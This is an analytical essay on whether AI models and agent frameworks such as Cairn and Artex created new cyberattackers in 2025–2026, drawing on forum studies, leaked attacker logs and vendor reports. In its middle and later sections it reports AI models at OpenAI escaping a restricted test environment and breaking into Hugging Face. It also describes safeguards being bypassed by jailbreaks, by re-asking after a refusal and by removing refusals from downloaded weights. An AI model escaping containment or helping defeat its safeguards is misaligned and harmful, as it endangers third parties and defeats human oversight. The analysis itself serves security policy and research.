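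Fear of arrest depends more on what people believe than on what tools they have. Victims reported about 62,000 computer misuse offences to Britain's national reporting service in the year to June 2026, a small fraction of the incidents the survey estimated. The service passes on to the police only those with good leads. The teenager in Lincolnshire received 150 hours of unpaid work and a year's supervision. He also lost assets worth more than £2 million, a sum that large mostly because his cryptocurrency had risen in value. A determined criminal might find these odds acceptable, but online warnings seem to have been enough to keep many British teenagers away from booters.

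Some criminologists doubt that more arrests always deter people. Collier and colleagues summarise research on hacker communities in which risk adds to the excitement and trouble with the police improves a member's reputation. This probably applies more to people who already belong to such a community than to casual customers who have never met another hacker.

Lack of interest also limits attacks. Most people don't want to attack anyone, and a better tool doesn't change that by itself. In the threshold model, this limit is N, and it can change quickly for reasons unrelated to tools, as it did when Russia invaded Ukraine.

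The number of attackers a cheap tool adds therefore depends on what else the crime requires. A booter's customer doesn't have to sell anything or launder money, whereas a would-be bank thief who downloads Zeus for free still needs infected computers, money mules and partners they can trust. This may be why booters seem to have brought in far more newcomers than the Zeus leak did.

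## Are AI models producing new attackers?

AI models had probably produced some new attackers by December 2026, but there is no good evidence that they had produced many. The clearest change is that one attacker could now try to break into more than a thousand websites in a few weeks. Most of the attackers investigators have described in detail were already criminals or appear to work for governments. The best-documented exception had little skill but still broke into at least 14 companies, though nobody has shown that he made any money.

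### The first cases

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an extortionist who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to scan thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. These cases involve a criminal and a suspected state group, and they provide little evidence about novices.

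Hughes and colleagues point out that the Chinese group used AI to run existing open-source tools on a larger scale, not to invent new methods. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of the group's attempts failed.

Novices had access to similar tools by then. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) mentions Villager, a newly released program from the Chinese company Cyberspike that used a DeepSeek model to carry out every stage of an attack. But its release doesn't show who used it.

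In February 2026, somebody leaked the customer records of WormGPT, a chatbot that its sellers advertised to criminals as free of safeguards. The records covered more than 19,000 people, according to AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools*. That is about a seventh of the number who had registered with the booter Webstresser. It is also much weaker evidence of attacks, because customers get only text that they still have to put to use, so the leak is best read as a count of people curious enough to sign up.

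### What beginners said on forums

The largest study of novices is by Hughes and colleagues. They searched their collection of criminal forums for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having a model write a program from a plain-language description, and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers then read 3,203 of them closely.

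The team chose 300 of these threads at random and another 300 to cover a range of topics. An open-weight model selected the other 2,603, which it classified as being about AI coding. The model was right about the subject roughly 80% of the time, but its finer classifications, such as whether someone had overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong, so the team relied on their own reading.

Most of the sample came from discussions of AI coding, where beginners would have boasted about any attack tools they had made with AI. The researchers found no significant evidence of this. Low-skilled users preferred ready-made scripts, which were plentiful and already worked. People who couldn't program also struggled to use a model's code, because they couldn't tell which part was broken or explain the problem to the model. Most users who reported success could already program, and they often used AI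 for their day jobs or hobbies.

Forum users showed plenty of interest in chatbots like WormGPT, but they mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and complained that the code didn't work. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. From late 2024, users also complained that tricks for getting around the safeguards of mainstream models were hard to find and stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models, but at the time these were slower and much less capable.

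AI made more difference in fraud and spam. Forum users used models to write messages for romance scams and to fill websites with text to earn advertising money. These businesses already depended on automation, and many earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

Under the threshold model, the AI models of 2022 to 2025 seem to have added few attackers because scripts and booters had already lowered the skill needed for simple attacks.

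### What changed on the forums in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. The total had grown by about 77,000 threads in seven months, compared with 98,000 in the previous three years. Talk of AI had probably become much more common, although the search terms included words as ordinary as "model", and changes in the collection could account for part of the growth.

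The main change was that forum users adopted Claude for programming in large numbers from January, as ordinary software companies did. They mostly used it for the routine code that an illegal business needs, and only rarely for attack software. Newcomers complained that getting anything useful took a lot of expertise. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then found they couldn't make money from it. Some users were experimenting with AI agents, mainly for administrative chores and running fake accounts.

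The researchers concluded that AI had not seriously disrupted hacking by the middle of 2026. Their findings are good evidence about people who use open forums but weak evidence about anyone else. Closed groups and state hackers don't post there, and the researchers accept that some communities may have moved to chat services such as Discord and Telegram. People with a method that works may also keep it secret, though the researchers argue that somebody would normally have started selling it.

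Forums may also become a worse place to look for novices as AI improves. Beginners in 2015 had to ask other people for help, which left a record, but a beginner in 2026 can ask a model and never visit a forum. The finding that newcomers valued the company of other hackers is based only on newcomers who had sought it out.

### The low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies

One such person may have come to light in June 2026. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that a friend of the researchers discovered an intruder using the friend's server to attack others. The friend copied the intruder's files before cleaning the machine. The files included more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, a similar tool from OpenAI.

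In the sessions, the attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude researched the targets, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and collected data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He broke into at least 14 companies. An attacker relying on somebody else's script would have been stuck when it failed, but this attacker could leave the problem to the model.

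This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can replace skill in a real break-in. It is weaker evidence that AI produced a new attacker, because the logs show only that he knew little, and he could have been running other people's scripts for years before he tried AI.

The attacker also had trouble turning the stolen data into money. Claude estimated what the data might be worth, but both tools refused more often once he asked how to profit from it. He eventually got a list of suggestions, such as extortion and selling access, but Help Net Security reports that nothing in the logs confirms he earned any money. He may have earned some after the friend copied the files. Still, the case fits the earlier pattern, in which criminals use tools to break in but have to find their own way to profit.

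### More attackers' logs

By the summer, researchers also saw established criminals taking up AI. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that high costs, restricted access and a lack of reasons to change had held criminals back, but all three obstacles were weakening. Criminals were mostly fitting AI into methods they already used.

In August, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* described a collection of logs that attackers had left exposed. Talos analysts judged the attackers' skill, making this one of the few sources that separate novices from experts. Skilled attackers gained far more from AI than novices, who could produce malware that worked but did little, and who couldn't improve it.

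One person with little understanding of programming used a model to write software for denial-of-service attacks. The model complied less readily as the person's aims became clearer, but it had already supplied a basic version. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, so they were probably not new to crime. Another user kept demanding that a model find serious flaws, apparently to collect the rewards companies pay for reporting them, and grew frustrated because they had no idea where to look.

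A more experienced French-speaking operator turned public research on a recent vulnerability into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. The operator's target list had 9,180 entries, and the stolen files came from 54 of them (about 0.6%). The most advanced operators, a group behind a toolkit called Hephaestus, ran break-ins mainly in Southeast Asia for several months, without human involvement during each attack.

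Both the logs and the forum study indicate that skill still matters. But Hughes and colleagues thought safeguards were slowing forum users down, while Cisco Talos thought they achieved little. This may be because the samples differed. People complain on forums when a model refuses, while the logs came mostly from people who had got far enough to build something.

Cisco Talos also pointed to an incident during a test at OpenAI, in which AI models escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to commit a crime, so the incident doesn't add to the attacker population, but it shows that they could carry out most of an attack for someone who did intend one.

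### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It states in a heading that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its examples are a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy, each of whom attacked many victims in a way that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

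The two cases it describes at greatest length don't involve beginners. One is a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The other involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large-scale data theft. One of them broke into a software company, used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, and left nearly all the work to AI agents.

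Like the title of GAO's 1996 chart, Anthropic's heading is about what an attack requires, not how many people attack. The Russian and ShinyHunters cases are mostly evidence that capable attackers had become faster. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable cases and that they aren't typical. It didn't estimate how many of its users were attackers or how many of those were new.

### Cairn

Until then, most of the cases involved general programming tools. In the autumn, researchers began to find attackers using AI agent frameworks, which make the process easier to repeat. One such framework, Cairn, is free, and security professionals also use it for penetration tests, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems. The user names a target and a goal. A model then chooses an action, checks the result and chooses the next action, until it reaches the goal or has nothing left to try.

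Users control Cairn through a web page, and some forget to protect it. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge searched the internet for these control panels in October and found more than 20 that were probably malicious and many that appeared to belong to legitimate testers. The people running the malicious ones all seemed to be after money.

There were fewer attackers than panels. Fourteen of the panels probably belonged to one Chinese-speaking group, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. The group was trying to get lasting access to online shops and payment systems, and it seemed to have automated giving Cairn new targets. It looks like an organised criminal business. NorForge also found several unrelated users. Much less is known about them, and some could be newcomers.

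*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) relays figures from Reuters. Starting on 25 September, a hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker used DeepSeek models and Claude Code, and paid about $5,000 in fees. The article links the story to NorForge's research, and the number of targets is close to that of NorForge's largest group, so Reuters and NorForge may well be describing the same campaign.

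These figures come to about $4 per target and $50 per breach, with a success rate of 8%. The fees don't include servers, the hacker's own time or the cost of turning a breach into cash. Even so, at that price it becomes worthwhile to attack companies that a criminal would once have skipped. The labour involved arguably stopped the Uber hackers from using most of their stolen passwords.

The number of attackers also becomes much harder to infer from the number of attacks. In the earlier invented example, 9,000 novices made 9,000 attempts a month and succeeded 180 times. Eight people as productive as the hacker in the Reuters story would make more than 9,000 attempts a month, and two of them would succeed more than 180 times. A large jump in attacks could therefore come from a handful of people, who might be beginners or experts.

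Cairn was also used, apparently for espionage. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One operator or a small team ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access to, or obtained data from, ten of them. The targets included chip manufacturers, defence bodies and human rights groups, and Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the aim was to collect intelligence for China.

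The success rate was much higher than in the Reuters figures, but the operators had chosen fewer targets, had sometimes researched them beforehand, and had customised Cairn. They mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and old vulnerabilities. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume of attacks but not their complexity.

### Artex

Artex spread even faster. A Chinese developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Criminals have often taken years to adopt new methods, so this speed suggests that the first users were already attackers looking for better tools.

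The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after hearing that attackers were using it, but copies and modified versions stayed online. On 17 October, a Chinese state-linked group called Vapor Panda began using Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) made the campaign public at the end of the month. According to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), the group has been active since 2021, and a person directed the agents throughout the 11 days that CrowdStrike described. CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine break-ins, according to Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026). That is fewer than one in 20 of the targeted organisations, although there may have been others that CrowdStrike couldn't confirm.

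Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed a similar change. Its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says that in September the most advanced attackers were just beginning to move from asking chatbots for help to using agents. By 16 November, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly using frameworks with several agents. Both papers describe people who were already attackers before they used agents.

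The FBI made the strongest official claim about novices in its alert of 13 November, warning that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once, and that a variety of attackers were using it. The alert mentions financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people, and a break-in at a backup service that gave access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. These cases show that Artex could do serious damage, but not how skilled the attackers were. In the second case, all the affected accounts were reached through a single break-in.

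More evidence, about hacking by states, came in December. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report that American officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several break-ins at government agencies. The officials believed AI had helped the hackers carry out the break-ins in quick succession, but it wasn't clear how serious the breaches were. The head of one security company told reporters that Artex users gain speed but lose stealth and depth. That may matter less to a novice, who isn't very stealthy anyway, than to a spy who hopes to stay hidden for years.

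### Do 4,200 exposed tools mean 4,200 attackers?

The largest number in the debate comes from Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems. It found about 4,200 running copies of AI hacking tools that anyone on the internet could reach (Abdullahi, 2026, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*). A few weeks earlier, the FBI had reported more than 1,600 exposed Artex consoles. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth, because Shadowserver also counted tools other than Artex.

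Many of the 4,200 copies probably belong to professional testers, students and curious programmers. NorForge found plenty of legitimate users even though it was looking for criminals. Some attackers also run several copies. To get from copies to attackers, we would need to know both of these things:

exposed attackers = exposed copies × share that are malicious ÷ copies per attacker

Nobody has published reliable values for either. If half of the copies are malicious and each attacker runs two, there are 1,050 attackers. If only a tenth are malicious and each attacker runs 14, as NorForge's largest group did, there are 30. Both sets of values are invented, and the second estimate is probably too low because few attackers are likely to run that many panels. But they show that the headline figure alone is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

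The true number of attackers could also be higher than either estimate, because the count misses people who put their control panel behind a password or a firewall. The total doesn't separate novices from anyone else either, since a copy of Artex looks the same in a scan whether a teenager or an intelligence service is running it.

### Open or closed models?

The table compares the main cases in which investigators identified the models. Closed models are available only through a company's service or its approved partners.

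| Case | Who was attacking | Models | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage in September 2025 (Anthropic) | State group | Claude | Closed |
| Break-ins at 14 companies (OALABS) | Low-skilled individual | Claude and OpenAI's models | Closed |
| Exposed logs (Cisco Talos) | People of all skill levels | Several | Mostly closed |
| Misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 (Anthropic) | States, criminals and political activists | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Closed |
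| 1,200 websites (Forlini) | Unidentified hacker | DeepSeek and Claude | Both |
| 25 Cairn operations (Zorz) | Probably Chinese spies | GLM 5.2 in 13, DeepSeek V4 in 12 | Open |
| Vapor Panda (Trent) | State-linked group | Mainly DeepSeek, and a second commercial model | Open, and one unknown |
| Artex in general (FBI) | Various | Mostly DeepSeek, also Claude, GPT and others | Mostly open |

Attackers seem to have moved towards open-weight models during 2026, though some of this shift may reflect where researchers looked. Anthropic can only see people who use Claude. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers Cisco Talos studied used mostly closed models, which is to be expected because Talos examined computers running products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The frameworks let users choose their model, and the FBI found that Artex users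 favoured DeepSeek because it was capable, cheap and had no visible safeguards when they presented the work as testing. Neither of the model families in the Cairn operations refused to help.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model may not be running it on their own computer. Artex connects to outside companies that host models, and the hacker in the Reuters story paid usage fees. A host that noticed these attackers could have cut off their access, as can happen to users of Claude, though they could then have switched hosts or run the model themselves. The 2026 cases are therefore good evidence that attackers valued cheap models that rarely refused, but weaker evidence that they needed to be able to download them.

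The only well-documented low-skilled attacker who broke into many companies used closed models. Whether future low-skilled attackers will use open-weight models probably depends on how easy the frameworks become to use.

### Who gets noticed?

Much of this evidence exists because attackers made mistakes. OALABS and Cisco Talos relied on files that attackers had failed to protect, and NorForge relied on open control panels. Careless people are more likely to be beginners, so these sources should overstate the share of novices. Even so, they describe many experienced criminals.

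The same bias hides government hackers. NorForge saw no sign of them on the open panels, and Snorre suggested that such groups would know how to protect their own panels. Unit 42 then reported that probable spies had been using Cairn during the previous two months. Other sources have the opposite bias. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks protect large organisations, which are more likely to attract spies than teenagers, so they may never learn of a novice who uses AI to break into a former school.

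Security firms also sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that such firms have a reason to present small experiments as a major trend. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since reports of misuse advertise its vigilance but also show that criminals found its product useful. The cases may still be real, and several companies with different interests have now described similar ones. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and several reports may describe the same campaign, so we can't tell from a growing number of reports how fast the number of attackers is growing.

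Official statistics are not yet recent enough to show whether AI models are producing new attackers. The latest Crime Survey for England and Wales covers crimes only up to May 2026, before Artex came out. Ransomware groups named a record number of victims in the third quarter of 2026, but nobody has connected the rise to Cairn or Artex.

The cases also lack most of the signs that would point to an influx of newcomers. Investigators have mainly found a few attackers who each make hundreds of attempts, whereas we would expect an influx to bring many attackers who each make a few. Some attackers made beginners' mistakes, such as leaving panels unprotected, but a group that ran more than 1,100 projects made that mistake too. No published study has traced the histories of a set of AI-using attackers to find out how many had attacked anyone before.

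The companies that host AI models could probably do this better than anyone. Their records show when each account opened and what its owner asked for, so they could serve the same purpose as the booters' leaked customer databases, although criminals using stolen accounts would distort the count. If Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek published how many accounts they closed each month for attempted hacking, and how many of those users showed any prior knowledge of hacking, researchers could see whether novices were arriving gradually or all at once. The figures would still omit people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

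## Does this history carry over to open models?

People will probably take up open-weight models much as they took up commodity hacking tools, slowly and with most newcomers struggling to make money from a break-in. The history of those tools is a much poorer guide to how much harm each newcomer could do, because exploit kits and leaked programs did one job and stopped when it failed, whereas an AI agent can look for another way in. Even gradual growth in the number of attackers could therefore lead to a large rise in break-ins.

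### The argument from precedent

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Packaged tools replaced skill that attacks used to require.
2. When they did, the number of attackers grew gradually, without a jump.
3. Open-weight models package skill in the same way.
4. So open-weight models will make the number of attackers grow gradually.

The first premise is true, since it requires only that some unskilled people became able to attack, as booter customers did. But some tools replaced far more skill than others. A booter did the whole attack for its customers, while people who downloaded Zeus for free still had to set it up, and some failed. Arguably, no packaged tool replaced an expert's judgement about what to do when an attack fails. That matters for the third premise, because a model can supply some of that judgement.

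The second premise has much less support. The booter records start about four years after booters went on sale to the general public, and the honeypots in the Metasploit study would have missed most beginners, so a jump could have gone unrecorded. A defender of the premise could reply that a really harmful jump would have been hard to miss. In the Crime Survey, computer misuse fell by more than half between 2017 and 2026, even though leaked exploits and cheap services were easy to find throughout. This is fair evidence against a lasting surge in successful attacks on individuals, but weaker evidence about the number of attackers, because novices with the old tools may have succeeded too rarely to show up in a victim survey.

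The tools also had very different effects. Booters probably brought in thousands of newcomers, while fewer new Zeus botnets appeared each month after the Zeus source code leaked than before. The prediction therefore depends on which tool an open model resembles. A downloaded model is most like leaked source code, since its user has to supply the computers and get everything running. But somebody could put a model behind a website and sell break-ins the way booters sell denial-of-service attacks, and people who could never set up the model themselves could then use it. Hughes and colleagues present the extreme version, a "crime-gang-in-a-box", as hypothetical, and in their data up to December 2025 they found no market for AI services that run booters, manage botnets or cash out.

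### A kit, a leaked program and a model

The third premise is the weakest, as a comparison on six points shows.

| | Exploit kit | Leaked program | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a patch stop it? | Yes, unless the seller adds newer exploits | A patch stops an exploit such as EternalBlue, but not a payload such as Babuk | No. A patch closes one way in, and the model can look for others |
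| Does it adapt to a new target? | It picks from a fixed set of exploits | Only if a programmer changes it | Often, by writing new code and trying again |
| What work remains for the user? | Finding visitors, supplying a payload, making money | Setting it up, maintaining it, usually breaking in, making money | Setting it up or renting it, choosing targets, making money |
| What does an attack cost? | Under 4 cents of traffic per infected computer in one case, plus rent | Almost nothing for the code, plus servers and labour | About $4 per target and $50 per break-in in one case |
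| Who can shut it down? | The seller or the police | Nobody | Nobody, if attackers run it themselves. A hosting company can cut off its customers |
| What do defenders gain? | A short list of flaws to patch first | Code they can study to write detection rules | A tool for finding flaws and investigating attacks |

Software updates ruined the exploit kits because each kit relied on a small set of known flaws. A model can try a different flaw or stolen passwords. Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI threatens layered defence, in which an intruder has to get past several barriers (summarised in CSET, 2025). Such a defence relies on most intruders failing or giving up at some point, but an agent can keep trying at little cost.

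Patches may also arrive too late more often. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers exploited in June, within 24 hours of sample exploit code being published. The US cybersecurity agency had just cut its patching deadline for the most dangerous flaws to three days, partly because of AI. The speed doesn't prove that AI was responsible, since attackers exploited Log4Shell within hours in 2021.

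Government tests give some idea of how well open models can adapt. In July, British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten runs. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and the model started with access to it, so a real break-in would usually be harder. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for about 20.

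In August, another Chinese company, Z.ai, released a stronger open model, GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April because of this ability, so anyone could download a similar model about four months later.

An agent's attack is expensive compared with a kit's. The hacker in the Reuters story paid more than 1,000 times as much per break-in as the Blackhole service paid for traffic per infected computer. But a company's network is usually worth far more than a home computer, and breaking into such a network used to take a person's time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared costs on tasks that both an open and a closed model could always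 solve. The closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, cost $12.50 per task, and the open one, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost 28 cents. Florêncio and Herley's argument implies that a steady fall in cost can make a whole class of victims profitable fairly suddenly, so the volume of attacks could jump even if the models improve gradually.

### The invented example with an agent

In the earlier invented example, each novice made one attempt a month and succeeded 2% of the time. Suppose instead that each of the 9,000 novices has an agent that makes 50 attempts a month and succeeds 8% of the time, while the 1,000 experts carry on as before.

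| | Experts only | Novices with the old tool | Novices with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts a month | 50,000 | 59,000 | 500,000 |
| Successes a month | 10,000 | 10,180 | 46,000 |

There are ten times as many attempts and 4.6 times as many successful attacks as with the experts alone. Novices now carry out 78% of the successful attacks, so their effect would be hard to miss in a count of victims, where previously it would have gone unnoticed.

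Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Attempts a month | Successes a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 46,000 |
| Novices succeed 2% of the time | 500,000 | 19,000 |
| Novices make one attempt a month | 59,000 | 10,720 |
| Only 900 novices join | 95,000 | 13,600 |
| No novices join, but experts make 230 attempts each | 230,000 | 46,000 |

The assumed number of attempts matters most and has the best support. One hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in a few weeks, and Forlini reports that the hacker had nothing more to do after starting them. Fifty attempts a month is modest by comparison, but at about $4 per target they would cost roughly $200. That is at least ten times the price of a month of booter attacks and might deter many teenagers.

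The 8% success rate comes from the same hacker, whose skill level is unknown. Vapor Panda had confirmed break-ins at less than 5% of its targets, and the French-speaking operator in the Cisco Talos logs got files from 0.6%. If novices did no better than that operator, successes would rise by only 27%. These attackers chose different kinds of targets, so none of the figures is a good estimate of what a beginner would achieve.

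There is no real evidence for the number of novices. If the experts also used agents, they could cause the same increase without any novices by making 230 attempts a month each, about a fifth as many as the Reuters hacker made.

The example also leaves out several things that would limit the increase. Thousands of agents looking for easy flaws would often find the same websites, much as Mirai's new operators fought over the same devices. Some victims would patch after the first break-in. The table counts any break-in as a successful attack, even if it earns nothing, and novices who never made any money might soon stop paying for agents.

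### What open weights add

Attackers don't need open weights to misuse AI. The best-documented novice attacker used closed models to break into 14 companies. In June, Anthropic reported on 832 accounts that it had shut down for hacking-related misuse. The share it classed as medium or high risk had risen from 33% to 56% in a year (Raj, 2026, *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?*). Users of closed models may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at finding the dangerous ones.

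But open weights do weaken the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government tests also found weak safeguards in other open models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and AISI got round this by asking again.

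People can also remove a downloaded model's refusals altogether. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) points to a version of Z.ai's smaller, cheaper model GLM-5.3 Flash, made by people who say they have removed its refusals. A company that finds a weakness in a closed model's safeguards can fix it for every user, but Z.ai can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

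jyn estimates that running even the smaller model requires $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. An organised gang could afford that, but a typical booter customer couldn't. Many novices will probably rent open models from hosting companies instead, and those companies can still cut them off.

If open models always catch up, restricting closed ones may only delay the problem. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that because of open models, it no longer mattered who had access to Mythos. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and described the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Organisations that used Mythos Preview early found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But defenders also need time to patch what they find, and Kenna Security's data suggest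 that organisations take about five months to patch 80% of their vulnerable machines, so the delay may be barely long enough.

### The dispute over open weights

Anthropic has given some of the strongest warnings about open models, though it doesn't want to ban them. In the company's July statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He worries that developers can't easily restrict or monitor how people use more capable open models, and can't withdraw them after release. He proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

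Critics point out that the companies behind closed models would gain from tighter scrutiny of their open rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that one critic, Trump administration adviser David Sacks, sees a risk that large companies will use safety rules to keep competitors out. This is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims. The American government's tests confirmed that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model for cyberattacks at the time. But capability tests don't show how many people will use a model for attacks.

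Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical. They expect AI to intensify existing cybercrime services rather than cause "a rupture", and argue that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. For example, Rowhammer, a complex attack on computer memory, works in the laboratory but has hardly featured in real cybercrime. Criminals may find that an old script works well enough and costs less than a model.

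Their view allows for new attackers. In the milder of their two scenarios, AI brings in more unskilled people, who produce a glut of poor-quality services built on code they don't understand. Their forum data also predate GLM-5.3. Users had complained that open models were slow and much less capable than closed ones, and that obstacle has since shrunk.

Sophos similarly found from its customers' cases that criminals were gradually adding AI to their existing methods, and that fully autonomous attacks remained unconfirmed at scale. Its clearest example was an established ransomware operator who used about a dozen agents to test ways around security software, which cut weeks of work to days. Sophos also warned that AI often leaves no trace in an attack, so its count of confirmed cases was probably too low.

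That warning also applies to an argument by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models. According to Blanco, Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly blamed GLM-5.3 for a serious attack, more than a month after its release. This was useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used.

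By the end of October, Lambert was less confident. Companies and researchers had disclosed many critical vulnerabilities in a week that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but saw the strain on people responding to attacks as a sign that the system was working. Defenders also use AI to look for flaws, so a rise in disclosures is weak evidence about the number of attackers.

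### Do open models help defenders more?

More than a hundred companies signed an open letter supporting open weights in July, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Supporters argue that bad people will get open models anyway and that good people can use them for defence. OpenAI signed the letter, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

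The best example for supporters of open models is Hugging Face. When the company discovered in July that an AI agent was attacking it, it first asked a closed model for help. The model's safeguards made it refuse, so Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, which helped it fend off the attack. CAISI (2026), the American testing institute, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, so the open model was only slightly out of date.

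ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* reports that the attackers were the closed OpenAI models that had escaped their restricted environment, and that it took weeks for everyone to work out what had happened. A company's control over its model's weights did not guarantee that it controlled the model.

The case shows that safeguards can shut out a legitimate defender in an emergency. It is much weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, since it is a single incident and a closed model without the refusals might have worked as well. AI companies could approve defenders for such access in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but small organisations might never apply, and they could use an open model without anyone's permission.

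Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders, and thinks it at least as likely to favour attackers. The answer probably depends on who is defending. A large software company can use a model to find and fix flaws before attackers do. A small business that leaves old flaws unpatched gains little from a better way to find new ones. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on access to models may divert money and attention from fixing such weaknesses.

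### Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot tried to make an open model less useful to attackers before releasing it. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

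| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in later training, which covered hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the hacking ability therefore seems to have come from general training in programming and working through long tasks, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model worse for everyone.

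The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Claude, which blocks advanced questions about attacks. The US government had accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way. If that explanation is right, a lack of attack material held Kimi K3 back, but its successor overcame most of that disadvantage without such material.

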